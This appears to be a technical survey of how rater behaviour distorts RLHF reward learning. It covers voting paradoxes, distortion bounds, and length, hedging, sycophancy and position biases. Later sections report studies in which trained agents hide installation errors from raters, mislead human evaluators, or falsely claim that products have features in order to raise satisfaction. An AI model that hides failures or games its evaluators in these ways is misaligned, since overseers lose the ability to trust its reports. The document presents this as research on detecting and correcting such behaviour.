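Borda count may not follow the majority, even if that is the aim. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red gets 7 points, blue 6 and green 2, so red wins although three of the five people like blue best. Red is arguably a good compromise because nobody ranks it last. But if green is removed, blue beats red by three votes to two.

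Borda count also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of the three blue supporters claim to prefer green to red, red's score falls to 5 and blue wins with 6. This only works with more than two options, because they lower the main rival's score in a comparison that doesn't involve their favourite. Paid raters may not care enough about the outcome to misreport, but users whose feedback trains a chatbot might.

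*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) shows that the same result applies to DPO and that the ranking can depend on which other answers each answer is compared with. In one example, half the raters value three answers at 6, 1 and 4, and the other half value them at 3, 9 and 4. Raising the third answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% moves the first answer above the second, even with unlimited data.

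They also describe how combining raters' comparisons can favor a middle option. Suppose a third of raters value short, medium and long summaries at 0, 1 and 4, a third at 4, 1 and 0, and a third at 0, 1 and 0. Short and long summaries each have a higher average value (1.33) than medium ones (1.0), but the medium summary beats each of them in 50.3% of comparisons, so it ranks first.

One study tested whether this matters outside invented examples, using a Pew Research Center survey in which 5,101 people said how likely they were to consider an electric car. It estimated rewards for three political groups and calculated which of the four possible replies would rank first. Borda count chose a reply that was each group's second or third preference, and changing how often each reply appeared as the alternative in a comparison changed the winner.

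### How far the result can fall short of the best average

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) work out how bad these effects can get. They assume that each rater assigns every option a value between 0 and 1 and chooses according to Bradley-Terry, with the same β for all raters. Distortion is the best achievable average value divided by the trained policy's average value, in the worst case over all populations of raters. A distortion of 1 means that the policy achieves the best average value for every population.

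Some loss is unavoidable because pairwise comparisons can fail to reveal which option has the highest average value. Let β be 5, and suppose about 2.5% of raters value option a at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and everything else at 0.01. Every option wins half its comparisons against every other, so the data can't distinguish a from the rest, even though a's average value is 0.025, about two and a half times that of any other option. This happens because the logistic curve is steepest at zero, so weak preferences shift win rates more per unit of value than strong ones.

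With one comparison per rater and many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β)).

If there is no limit on how far the policy can move from its starting model, the distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this.

| β | How often a rater picks an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Unavoidable distortion | Upper bound for RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
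| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

For large β, RLHF's worst case is at least about β, or twice the unavoidable figure.

A limit on drift makes the worst case far worse. Suppose β is 10, one rater in 5,000 values b at 1 and both a and c at 0, and everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. Option c almost always beats the other two, but b beats it slightly more often than a does (2.5 times in 10,000 against 2.2) because the few raters who favor b favor it strongly. If nearly all the comparisons involve c, the reward model scores b above a. This is harmless as long as the policy can produce c. But if the starting model almost never writes c and the limit on drift keeps it that way, the policy is left with a and b. It then produces b, which has an average value of 0.0002, instead of a, which has 0.1.

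Gölz and colleagues prove that under a drift limit, RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β and is unbounded for some ways of sampling pairs. Nash learning, which trains against other policies instead of a score, keeps distortion to the unavoidable minimum in all these settings. The bad cases for RLHF depend on comparison data very different from the starting model's own answers. Developers often draw the pairs from the starting model, and how large RLHF's distortion can get in that case is an open question.

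A policy that does well on average can still serve one group badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) assumes that the system knows which of several groups each user belongs to, for example from account settings. The groups may overlap, so training a separate policy for each would give some users several policies. The paper's algorithm learns one policy that depends on a user's memberships, and it limits distortion to the unavoidable level for every group at once. It needs only one comparison per user, and the number of users required grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group.

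The test used people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. The worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Choosing among four coffees is much easier than writing answers. The guarantee also covers only groups that someone has listed.

### Finding types of rater

Pairwise comparisons from anonymous raters may not be enough to discover groups that nobody knows in advance. Suppose half the raters rank three answers a, b, c and the other half rank them c, b, a. Every pair splits 50–50. The same is true if half rank them b, a, c and half c, a, b. Everyone's second choice is b in the first population and a in the second, but no number of separate pairs would show the difference. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* reports a general result of this kind, that identifying the groups requires rankings of at least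 three answers.

A ranking of three options helps because it records several choices by one person. In the example, the two populations produce completely different rankings. Several pairwise comparisons from the same rater can provide the same information, so a developer who discards rater identities loses information that may be impossible to recover.

Once we know the types, Shirali and colleagues argue, we should average their rewards. Each type's choices determine its rewards only up to an added constant, so the combined ranking shouldn't depend on these constants. Maximising the reward of the worst-off type violates this requirement, because adding 10 to one type's rewards can change which type is worst off. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum satisfies it. But even averaging requires a common scale. If we set β to 1 for everyone, a type that answers more consistently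 gets larger reward gaps and therefore more weight in the average.

Ordinary DPO doesn't maximise this average, because it treats the average choice probability as the probability for an average rater. In the 80/20 example with β = 1, the average reward gap between A and B is −1.2. A rater with that gap would choose A 23% of the time, but A actually wins 58% of the time. Shirali and colleagues derive an approximate correction to the DPO loss, which requires each comparison to come with a second one from the same rater.

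If raters of every type answer every pair, the paper shows how to construct a loss that leads to the right policy given enough data. But this loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and the paper proves that no loss of this direct kind can use the other pairs and still lead to the right policy. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average the outputs, which takes more training and storage.

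### Learning a distribution of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a method that doesn't need to know anything about the raters. Distributional preference learning gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler version, each answer has a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and

P(a over b) = Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(s(a)² + s(b)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. Answers that divide raters should get wide distributions.

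The researchers tested both versions on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer for half the pairs and the less harmful answer for the other half. The reward models' training data didn't include which question the rater had answered. The researchers then ran the models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help, and counted how often the models scored the harmful answer higher. In the table, "cautious" means comparing answers by the 1st percentile of each answer's score distribution.

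| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and deviation | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and deviation, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| List of scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| List of scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

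Failures fell only when answers were scored by the low end of the learned distribution. Scoring them by the mean did slightly worse than an ordinary reward model. For instance, suppose a safe refusal has a mean score of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5, while a harmful answer has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The harmful answer has the higher mean, but at the 1st percentile it scores −1.5 and the refusal scores −0.2.

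The distributions also show that a dataset mixes different aims. Siththaranjan and colleagues calculated the share of the variation in scores due to differences between answers rather than hidden context. For the version with a mean and deviation, this share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data and 0.77 on the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 on the mixture. The other version gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41, so the shares can be compared only within a version.

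A wide distribution shows that raters disagree about an answer, but it doesn't show why they disagree. A cautious policy may also avoid answers that are very valuable to a minority, such as the advice about Pell Grants.

### Unanimous preferences and reweighting

A real reward model calculates scores from features of the answer, so not every combination of scores is possible. Because of this restriction, the fitted model can contradict even a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, illustrate this with a single rater who cares mostly about accuracy and slightly about friendliness. Answer a is much friendlier than b, while c is slightly more accurate and slightly less friendly than b. If the total weight on the two features is limited, fitting puts nearly all of it on friendliness, because two of the three comparisons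 depend on a large difference in friendliness. The model then ranks b above c, although the rater prefers c. With several raters, this can happen without an explicit limit, because their disagreement already penalises large reward gaps.

They prove that more flexible formulas, such as polynomials of any fixed degree, can fail in the same way. But the proof uses a set of answers that grows with the degree, so it doesn't show that a large network would fail on an ordinary dataset.

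A reward that is a weighted sum of features respects unanimous preferences, under some further assumptions, if the feature differences between compared answers all have the same size and are spread evenly across all directions. It can still conflict with majority preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest reweighting real comparisons to approximate such data, but leave this to future work. They also cite a proof that reweighting the Bradley-Terry loss can keep near-identical copies of an answer from distorting the result.

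*Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) instead imposes the preferences directly as constraints on the feature weights, with one constraint for each unanimous pair and, where possible, one for each majority preference. Any solution respects both unanimous and majority preferences, but a solution may not exist.

Richer features make it easier to fit the choices, but they also expose conflicts. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's excess loss into the loss from information that the features discard and the loss from forcing the remaining preferences into a single score. If the features can't distinguish two answers in a cycle, the model can't detect the cycle until a feature that distinguishes them is added. In experiments that included preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers,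 the total loss was often lowest with an intermediate number of features. With unlimited data, a flexible model could ignore any feature that didn't help, so this result is presumably due in part to limited data or imperfect training.

### When a single reward follows the majority

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it breaks so many rules of fair voting. Part of their answer is that most datasets contain only one judgment per pair. An option's Borda count is then the number of opponents it beat, so an option that beat all the others has the highest count and gets the highest reward.

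When several raters judge each pair, a developer can produce the same situation by replacing their answers with the majority's choice. In the colour example, blue then beats both rivals, red beats one and green beats none, so the ranking matches the majorities. In the example where Bradley-Terry ranked B above A, majority labels put A first. Majority labels therefore address the problem raised in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), which shows that an ordinary fit can violate majorities even when every pair is compared equally often.

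The guarantee is weaker when each pair has only one judgment, because it concerns the recorded winners, not the majority preference. If raters prefer a to b by 60% to 40%, a single judgment contradicts the majority 40% of the time. The theorem also applies only if raters have compared the winner with all its rivals, but many datasets contain only two responses per prompt.

Majority labels also discard the size of the majority, so a 51% preference counts as much as a unanimous one. In the 80/20 example, they would widen the fitted gap in favour of the option with the lower average value. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) aims to represent groups of raters in proportion to their size, and proves that its method follows every majority only in a limiting case. Xiao and colleagues find that RLHF fails their own test of fairness between groups.

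One policy for everybody is sometimes the better choice even when raters disagree. Shirali and colleagues mention questions where a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. A single policy is also the only option when the system can't identify the user's type.

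## Finding errors that all lean the same way

Pooling raters cancels their mistakes only if different raters make different mistakes. If most raters favour longer answers, for example, adding more raters won't remove that bias from the average. The choice model can then fit the bias perfectly and include it in the learned reward.

Suppose the shorter of two answers is truly better by 0.5 units of reward, but length adds 0.8 to the appeal of the longer one. The log-odds of choosing the longer answer are 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so raters pick it 57% of the time. Bradley-Terry fits this exactly by giving the longer answer a reward 0.3 higher. More data makes the wrong ranking more likely. The probability that a majority favours the longer answer is about 93% after 101 comparisons, and nearly 100% after 1,001.

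Training then magnifies the error. When the drift penalty has strength λ = 0.1, training on the true reward would multiply the odds of the shorter answer by about 150. Training on the biased reward instead multiplies the odds of the longer answer by about 20.

Checking whether choices fit a single score doesn't detect errors that all lean the same way. If length adds the same bonus to an answer in every comparison, each answer still has one score, its true reward plus the bonus, and the log-odds still sum to zero around every loop of comparisons. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* gives another example, a preference for familiar formats. Accuracy on held-out comparisons doesn't reveal the bias either, because those choices come from the same raters and share the same bias. Finding it requires information that ordinary comparisons lack, such as the results of an experiment that changes an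 answer's length but not its quality.

### Limited attention and default answers

Economists' theory of rational inattention offers one account of where such leans come from. Examining two options takes effort, so a person examines them only as far as seems worthwhile and otherwise relies on habit or first impressions. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* turns this into a model of raters:

log-odds = default + attention × true gap.

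The true gap is the reward gap a rater would perceive after considering everything relevant. Attention is zero or larger, plays the role of β, and can differ from pair to pair. The default is the rater's tendency to choose one option whatever its merits, for instance because it comes first or looks more polished. The formula follows from the theory only under restrictive conditions, and the paper uses it as a simplified description of raters.

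Attention multiplies the true gap but not the default, so an inattentive rater relies more on her default. In the length example, the default is 0.8 and attention is 1. If attention doubled, the log-odds for the longer answer would be 0.8 − 2 × 0.5 = −0.2. Raters would then pick the longer answer 45% of the time, so the majority would be right even though their default preference for length had not changed.

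We can't tell from the choices alone which of these quantities produced them. Each row below gives log-odds of 0.3, and therefore a 57% probability of choosing the longer answer.

| Default | Attention | True gap in favour of the longer answer | What is going on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.3 | It is slightly better |
| 0 | 0.1 | 3 | It is much better, but the difference is hard to see |
| 0.8 | 1 | −0.5 | It is worse, and raters like length |
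| 0.8 | 0.25 | −2 | It is much worse, raters like length, and the difference is hard to see |

Any rewards can fit the data, because each pair's default can equal the observed log-odds minus attention times the proposed reward gap.

When raters split almost evenly, the two answers may be equally good, or one may contain a dangerous mistake that few raters notice. Under Bradley-Terry, both cases imply a small reward gap. The paper recommends being especially suspicious of near-even splits on pairs that matter for safety, where a hidden difference is most plausible.

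Low attention also increases the number of labels needed. The information a choice gives about the true gap falls with the square of attention, so halving attention roughly quadruples the number of labels. With a true gap of 1 and no default, a developer needs about 10 answers to be 95% sure that the majority favours the better option if attention is 1, about 40 if it is one half, and about 170 if it is one quarter. A developer who sends raters the pairs with the most uncertain predictions may therefore be paying for many answers about pairs that raters can't tell apart. If there is a default in the wrong direction, no number of answers will help.

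### Response times and gaze

Measurements of how a rater reaches her choice could help separate these explanations. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* reanalyses a psychology experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 comparisons. In each comparison, they saw two tilted bars and chose the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so the true gap between the two options is known on every trial. They also recorded response times and eye movements.

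People differed greatly in how reliably they saw the same difference in quality. The slope that converts the true gap into log-odds ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, so when two options were one step apart, the least reliable person chose correctly 61% of the time and the most reliable 94%.

Response times carried information about how much better one bar was than the other. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap, far more than the choice did but still very little per trial.

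Like a default, longer gaze was associated with choices leaning towards one option. At the same true gap in quality, the log-odds of choosing a bar were 0.91 higher when people looked at it for a second longer than at the other, nearly the effect of a full step of quality. This doesn't show that looking caused the choice, since people may look longer at an option they already favour.

The result from tilted bars may not carry over to chatbot answers. In the bar task, slow choices meant small gaps between the options, but a rater who overlooks a subtle error in an answer may choose quickly because she has noticed nothing to think about. Reading time also depends on the length of the answers. Annotation platforms typically record response times already, so developers could test the idea on real preference data with little extra effort.

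### Length

People often choose the longer of two responses, but the rate varies a lot between datasets. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI raters, people chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons and AI raters in 64.9%. When people called a pair a tie and the AI rater didn't, the rater picked the longer response 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. In the dataset that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) examines, the chosen responses averaged 956 characters and the rejected ones 940.

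Such figures can't establish a bias, because a longer answer may be longer for good reasons. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) came closer to a direct test in *JudgmentBench*. They had a language model write legal documents at three levels of quality, labelled excellent, good and intermediate, and asked practising lawyers to compare them. The lawyers preferred the higher-level document 66.9% of the time. But that document was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs, so no statistical adjustment could have separated the effect of quality from the effect of length.

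The researchers therefore reversed the length difference. They kept each excellent document and had the language model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one by as much as it had been shorter. Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 of these pairs in random order.

| Pair | Chose the excellent document when it was longer | Chose it when it was shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent and intermediate | 74.4% | 42.8% |
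| Excellent and good | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All 300 | 70.3% | 43.7% |

We can separate the effect of length from that of everything else if we assume that length helps the excellent document in the first case exactly as much as it hurts that document in the second. On the log-odds scale, length then contributes 0.56 and everything else 0.30, the same pattern as in the example at the start of this section. Yang and colleagues calculate in percentage points and attribute about 66% of the original advantage to length.

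They don't call all of this bias, because the longer rewrites may have contained more useful analysis. With only 12 lawyers, the 26.7-point drop also has a wide confidence interval, from 11.3 to 41.1. But they suggest the lawyers may have saved time by relying on cues such as length, since the median comparison took 1.9 minutes.

In the original comparisons, lawyers chose the better document about as often when the difference in length was smallest (64.0%) as when it was largest (65.7%). They may have responded to which document was longer but not to how much longer it was. If so, a correction that subtracts a fixed amount of reward per word would be wrong even if its average size were right.

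Developers have tried to remove the preference for length from training data, and have sometimes overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five public reward models on school mathematics problems. For each problem, they compared an incorrect answer of about 184 words with a correct answer of about 171 words, and then with a wordier version of the correct answer that ran to about 477 words. Length should not affect which answer wins. The oldest model, based on DeBERTa, did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually preferred the correct answer when it was long. Several newer models, trained on data curated to discourage wordiness, made the opposite error and sometimes preferred a short incorrect answer to a long correct one.

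Their remedy edits the reward model's internal activations, the list of numbers from which it computes the reward. They average these lists over wordy correct answers and over concise correct answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, is a direction p that represents wordiness. For a new answer with activations h, they compute the reward from

h − (p·h)p,

which removes the part of h that lies along p. This needs few examples and no retraining.

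On a general set of answers, the correction reduced the correlation between reward and length in the DeBERTa model from 0.61 to 0.07. When five reward models each picked the best of 64 answers to mathematics problems, the correction raised average accuracy only from 62.1% to 62.8%. Accuracy on the RewardBench 2 benchmark fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, try to suppress such cues without having to identify them first. Their reward is a sum of non-negative factors, and training pushes most of the factors towards zero, in the hope that only meaningful ones remain. They report that policies exploit this reward model less than they exploit ordinary reward models. But the comparisons don't mark length as a mistake, so if length predicts raters' choices well across the whole dataset, training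 will probably keep a factor for it.

### Confidence and agreement with the user

Fein and colleagues also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. A good reward model should prefer a plain correct answer to a hedged correct one, and a hedged wrong answer to a plain wrong one. All five models preferred the plain wrong answer to the hedged one. When only the correct answer was hedged, accuracy fell by 22.6% on average.

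Removing the hedging direction reduced the bias in every model. The models then preferred plain answers on questions they got right and hedged answers on questions they got wrong, so they had some information about their own reliability that the bias had obscured.

Agreement with the user was harder to correct. The researchers took questions on which a reward model preferred the right answer and added a user's suggestion to each one.

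| Reward model | Prefers the wrong answer the user suggests | Prefers the right answer the user suggests |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 24% | 96% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 31% | 89% |

Without bias, the first column would be 0% and the second 100%. Subtracting a single direction did not work here. When it reduced agreement with wrong suggestions, it also reduced agreement with right ones or did other damage. Agreeing with a user who is right is part of a good answer, so the model's representation of agreement overlaps with its representation of quality.

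Reward models don't necessarily get these leans from people, since AI raters labelled much of the public training data and networks can also pick up shortcuts of their own. But there is direct evidence from human choices for the lean toward agreement. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) cites an analysis of existing preference data by Sharma and colleagues, which found that people were more likely to prefer responses that match the user's views.

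### Order of presentation

A preference for whichever answer comes first is easier to handle, because developers control the order. Suppose coming first adds 0.8 to an answer's log-odds of being chosen, and one answer's true reward is higher by 0.5. Raters pick the better answer 79% of the time when it comes first and 43% of the time when it comes second. With random order the average is 61%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.43, so the ranking is right and the gap is slightly too small. If we record the order and average the two log-odds, 1.3 and −0.3, we recover the true gap of 0.5.

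Randomizing the order of the answers turns position bias into noise because position is unrelated to an answer's content. It can't do the same for length bias, because an answer has the same length in either position.

AI raters show a clear bias toward the first answer. In *PRIMEAPE*, when they saw the same pair in both orders, they chose whichever answer came first for 15.0% of pairs and whichever came second for 4.2%. There is less evidence about people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people answering multiple-choice questions with shuffled options picked the first of four options 20.9% of the time, slightly less than the 25% expected by chance. That task differs from comparing two answers, but the result gives no sign that people generally favor the first option.

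Randomising the order of replies in training may not be enough if the test uses a fixed order. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a model trained to predict preferences from pairs of replies in random order. It scored 94.9% on a test in which the preferred reply always came first. When the researchers scored every pair in both orders, the model favoured whichever reply came first in 75.8% of pairs. Half the difference between a pair's two scores measures the effect of content, and half their sum measures the effect of order. On average, the effect of order was 1.5 times as large as the effect of content.

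### The rater's condition

A rater's attention can also change while she works. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) uses records from 2,571 people who each labelled 200 small photographs and answered ten extra questions that checked their attention. Overall accuracy was 94.9%, but some people's accuracy changed considerably within a session. One person labelled about 120 images almost perfectly before their accuracy dropped sharply. They failed four of the ten attention checks, but two others whose accuracy drifted more gradually passed theirs. These three were chosen as clear examples, so they don't show how common drift is.

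Long runs of the same answer are another warning sign. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 at the start to between 1.7 and 1.9 by the sixth or seventh batch, though the rise was consistent for only two of the three. Agreement between them fell most steeply in those late batches. In pairwise comparisons, a tired rater who keeps pressing the same button would favour one position, and randomizing the order of the options would turn that bias into noise.

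Random order would not help if a rater's condition changed what she likes. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that people who work for long periods with distressing material may come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort and validation. If 20% of judgments come from raters in this state, and they choose the comforting response 15 percentage points more often, its overall share rises by 3 points. A pair that would have split 50–50 then splits 53–47, which is a reward gap of 0.12. With λ = 0.1, this small gap multiplies the odds of the comforting response by 3.3.

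Shared working conditions would also make the shift harder to measure, without changing its size. By the paper's calculation, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide only as much information as 48 independent raters.

The evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, and nobody has shown that strain changes preference ratings, so this is still a hypothesis. Developers could test it by checking whether preferences drift over a session, or shift when the amount of distressing material changes, after allowing for changes in topic, instructions and the model that wrote the answers. They would need rater identities and timestamps, which public datasets often lack.

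### Raters who see only part of what happened

Even an attentive rater can't judge what she doesn't see. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies an agent that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The agent can add an instruction to its command that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the rater has to guess whether the agent never tried to install it, or tried and failed but hid the errors. Lang and colleagues assume that she averages the reward over these possibilities, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is, and then chooses by the Bradley-Terry rule.

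Suppose installation succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6, a visible failure −3, a hidden failure −4 and not trying 0. The table gives each plan's average reward, and the average the rater perceives if she thinks there is a 50% or 90% chance that a silent log means a hidden failure.

| Plan | True average | Perceived, 50% suspicion | Perceived, 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Install and show errors | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
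| Install and hide errors | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Don't install | 0 | −2.0 | −3.6 |

The reward model learns the values the rater perceives, so at 50% suspicion the agent learns to hide errors, even though showing them is actually better. Showing errors earns more reward only when the rater's suspicion exceeds 75%. The agent need not intend to deceive, since training reinforces whichever behaviour earns more reward.

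Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. The learned policy looks better than the truly best policy because it leads raters to overestimate it more. In the opposite problem, overjustification, the agent sacrifices real reward to stop raters from underestimating it. For example, if a successful installation normally leaves no message and the rater suspects that the agent did nothing, the agent learns to print long logs that she would rather not read. Lang and colleagues prove that if what happened fully determines what the rater sees, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults compared with a truly best policy that looks worse.

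In principle, a developer can correct for this by including what the rater sees and believes in the choice model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations in which they knew the rater's beliefs exactly. The standard method never found the best policy, while the corrected one found it in three of the simulations. They attributed one of these successes to luck, because the data did not fully determine the reward.

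The rater's comparisons cannot resolve the remaining ambiguity. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the rater thinks the two cases equally likely, we can add 10 to the reward for success with suppression and subtract 10 from the reward for success without it, and none of her choices will change. The altered reward function fits the comparisons perfectly but favours hiding errors. In real tasks, the developer would also have to find out what each rater believes.

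A follow-up, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025), considers giving the reward model only the observations the rater had, which at least removes the mismatch between what she judged and what the reward model receives. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) examines raters' beliefs about the agent's abilities. A rater may approve of a path because she expects the agent to act perfectly later on, which it may never learn to do. A human study confirmed that such beliefs change people's preferences.

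Training can also make raters' judgments worse when the only thing they can't see is the correct answer. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people judged whether a language model's answers were correct, before and after the model was trained with RLHF. Their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on a question-answering task and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. People approved of more answers after training, although the answers were no more accurate, and they accepted wrong answers as right more often. Models trained on a more accurate reward misled people much less, which suggests that errors in the learned reward were the cause.

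### Showing raters the consequences

One way to help raters is to show them an answer's consequences before they judge it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise customers. The chatbot can see the full specifications of three products, but the customer can't. Buying a product that lacks a required feature is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. Buying a product that has the feature is worth up to 1, depending on how close its price is to that of the cheapest suitable option.

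When raters judged the conversation as soon as it ended, training steadily raised their satisfaction while the customers' true benefit fell below zero. For instance, the chatbot said that televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted when none did. In the alternative method, a language model simulated the purchase and its outcome, and the rater judged after seeing both. Satisfaction and true benefit then both rose, and the chatbot said that no 8K television was available.

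The method works because a persuasive answer can change the rater's prediction of the outcome but not the simulated outcome. The simulator can make mistakes, but the chatbot gains nothing by trying to influence it, as long as the simulator doesn't read the conversation when it works out the product's features. The results also held for restaurant recommendations and course advice. The training data came from a language model acting as customer and rater, but Liang and colleagues also found higher satisfaction and better outcomes in a study with real people. The effects of legal or medical advice would be much harder to simulate than the outcome of buying a television, which is quick and clear.

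### Careful judgments and written reasons

A developer who can afford only a few careful judgments can use them to correct many cheap ones. Suppose an AI rater prefers the longer answer in 65% of 10,000 pairs, and careful human raters also judge 500 of those pairs. On those 500, the AI rater prefers the longer answer 64% of the time and the human raters 55%. The 9-point difference estimates how much more often the AI rater prefers longer answers than careful human raters do. Subtracting it from 65% gives a corrected figure of 56% for the whole set.

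This estimate is unbiased if the careful judgments are, but its precision depends on the 500 pairs, and adding more cheap labels can't improve it beyond a certain point. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, therefore remove only part of the estimated bias when it is uncertain. They apply the correction to each training update, and with abundant cheap labels the best share to remove is

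a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is the bias of the cheap labels, n is the number of careful ones, and S/n measures the noise in the correction. If B² equals S/n, the method removes half of the estimated bias. With four times as many careful labels it removes 80%. The method estimates these quantities during training. With few human labels, it outperformed earlier corrections of this kind for reward models and for DPO, in experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters.

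The careful judgments must not share the bias they are meant to correct. If people also favour longer answers, as the lawyers apparently did, the method makes the AI rater agree with people but leaves the shared bias in place. Careful raters therefore need more time, better information or a way to check facts, not just a reputation for reliability.

Written explanations can reveal when a rater makes the right choice for the wrong reasons. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared the explanations of AI raters with critiques that people had written of the same answers. Even strong models gave flawed explanations for many of their correct choices, 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some explanations were false, and in others the rater criticized trivial points and missed the main fault.

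The researchers then gave AI raters an extra reward during training when their main criticisms matched the human ones. These raters chose more accurately on held-out pairs than raters rewarded only for their choices. Because human critiques are expensive, the researchers also trained a model to predict the extra reward from a small set of them. Using the predicted rewards worked about as well as using human critiques throughout.

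A rater's explanation is weak evidence of what caused their choice. In Wu's choice-blindness experiment, people defended answers they had rejected. A rater drawn to an answer by its length may also sincerely praise its thoroughness. Changing the length and asking again, as Yang and colleagues did, tests the effect of length more directly.

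## Testing how much a wrong model of the rater matters

Every choice model is wrong about raters to some degree, so a developer needs to know how much a given error affects the learned reward. Three groups of researchers have studied this question using demonstrations, in which the person performs the task herself, and their results apply only partly to comparisons.

### Two results about small errors

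Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, consider a learner that assumes one rule of behaviour while the demonstrator follows another. They measure the error in the model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two rules, and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the inferred and true reward parameters.

Their first result is pessimistic. However little we allow the demonstrator's behaviour to diverge from the assumed rule, some demonstrator within that limit would lead the learner to a squared error more than half the largest possible. The recorded actions are the ones this demonstrator is most likely to take, so the error isn't due to unlucky data. In their example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the demonstrator prefers low numbers but is also attracted to a tiny interval next to 1. The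 interval is so narrow that her behaviour as a whole hardly departs from the assumed rule. If the one recorded action falls inside it, the learner infers that she prefers high numbers.

The construction puts the odd behaviour exactly where the data are, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. It also needs a continuous range of actions, so it doesn't apply directly to a choice between two clips.

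Their second result is a limit on the damage:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × divergence.

The divergence is averaged over the situations the demonstrator encounters and calculated at the true reward. The result requires the data to determine the reward uniquely, which rules out problems like the undetermined constant. It also requires the logarithm of each action's probability to be strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c. Roughly, if an action becomes less attractive as a parameter rises, it can't become attractive again as the parameter keeps rising. Simple tasks can break this condition. In one 3-by-3 grid, moving up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

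With unlimited data, the learner picks the parameters with the lowest loss. The loss at the true parameters exceeds the lowest conceivable value by exactly the divergence, so it exceeds the loss at the learned parameters by at most the divergence. If the true parameters are a distance d from the learned ones, their loss is also higher by at least cd²/2. So cd²/2 is at most the divergence, which gives the limit.

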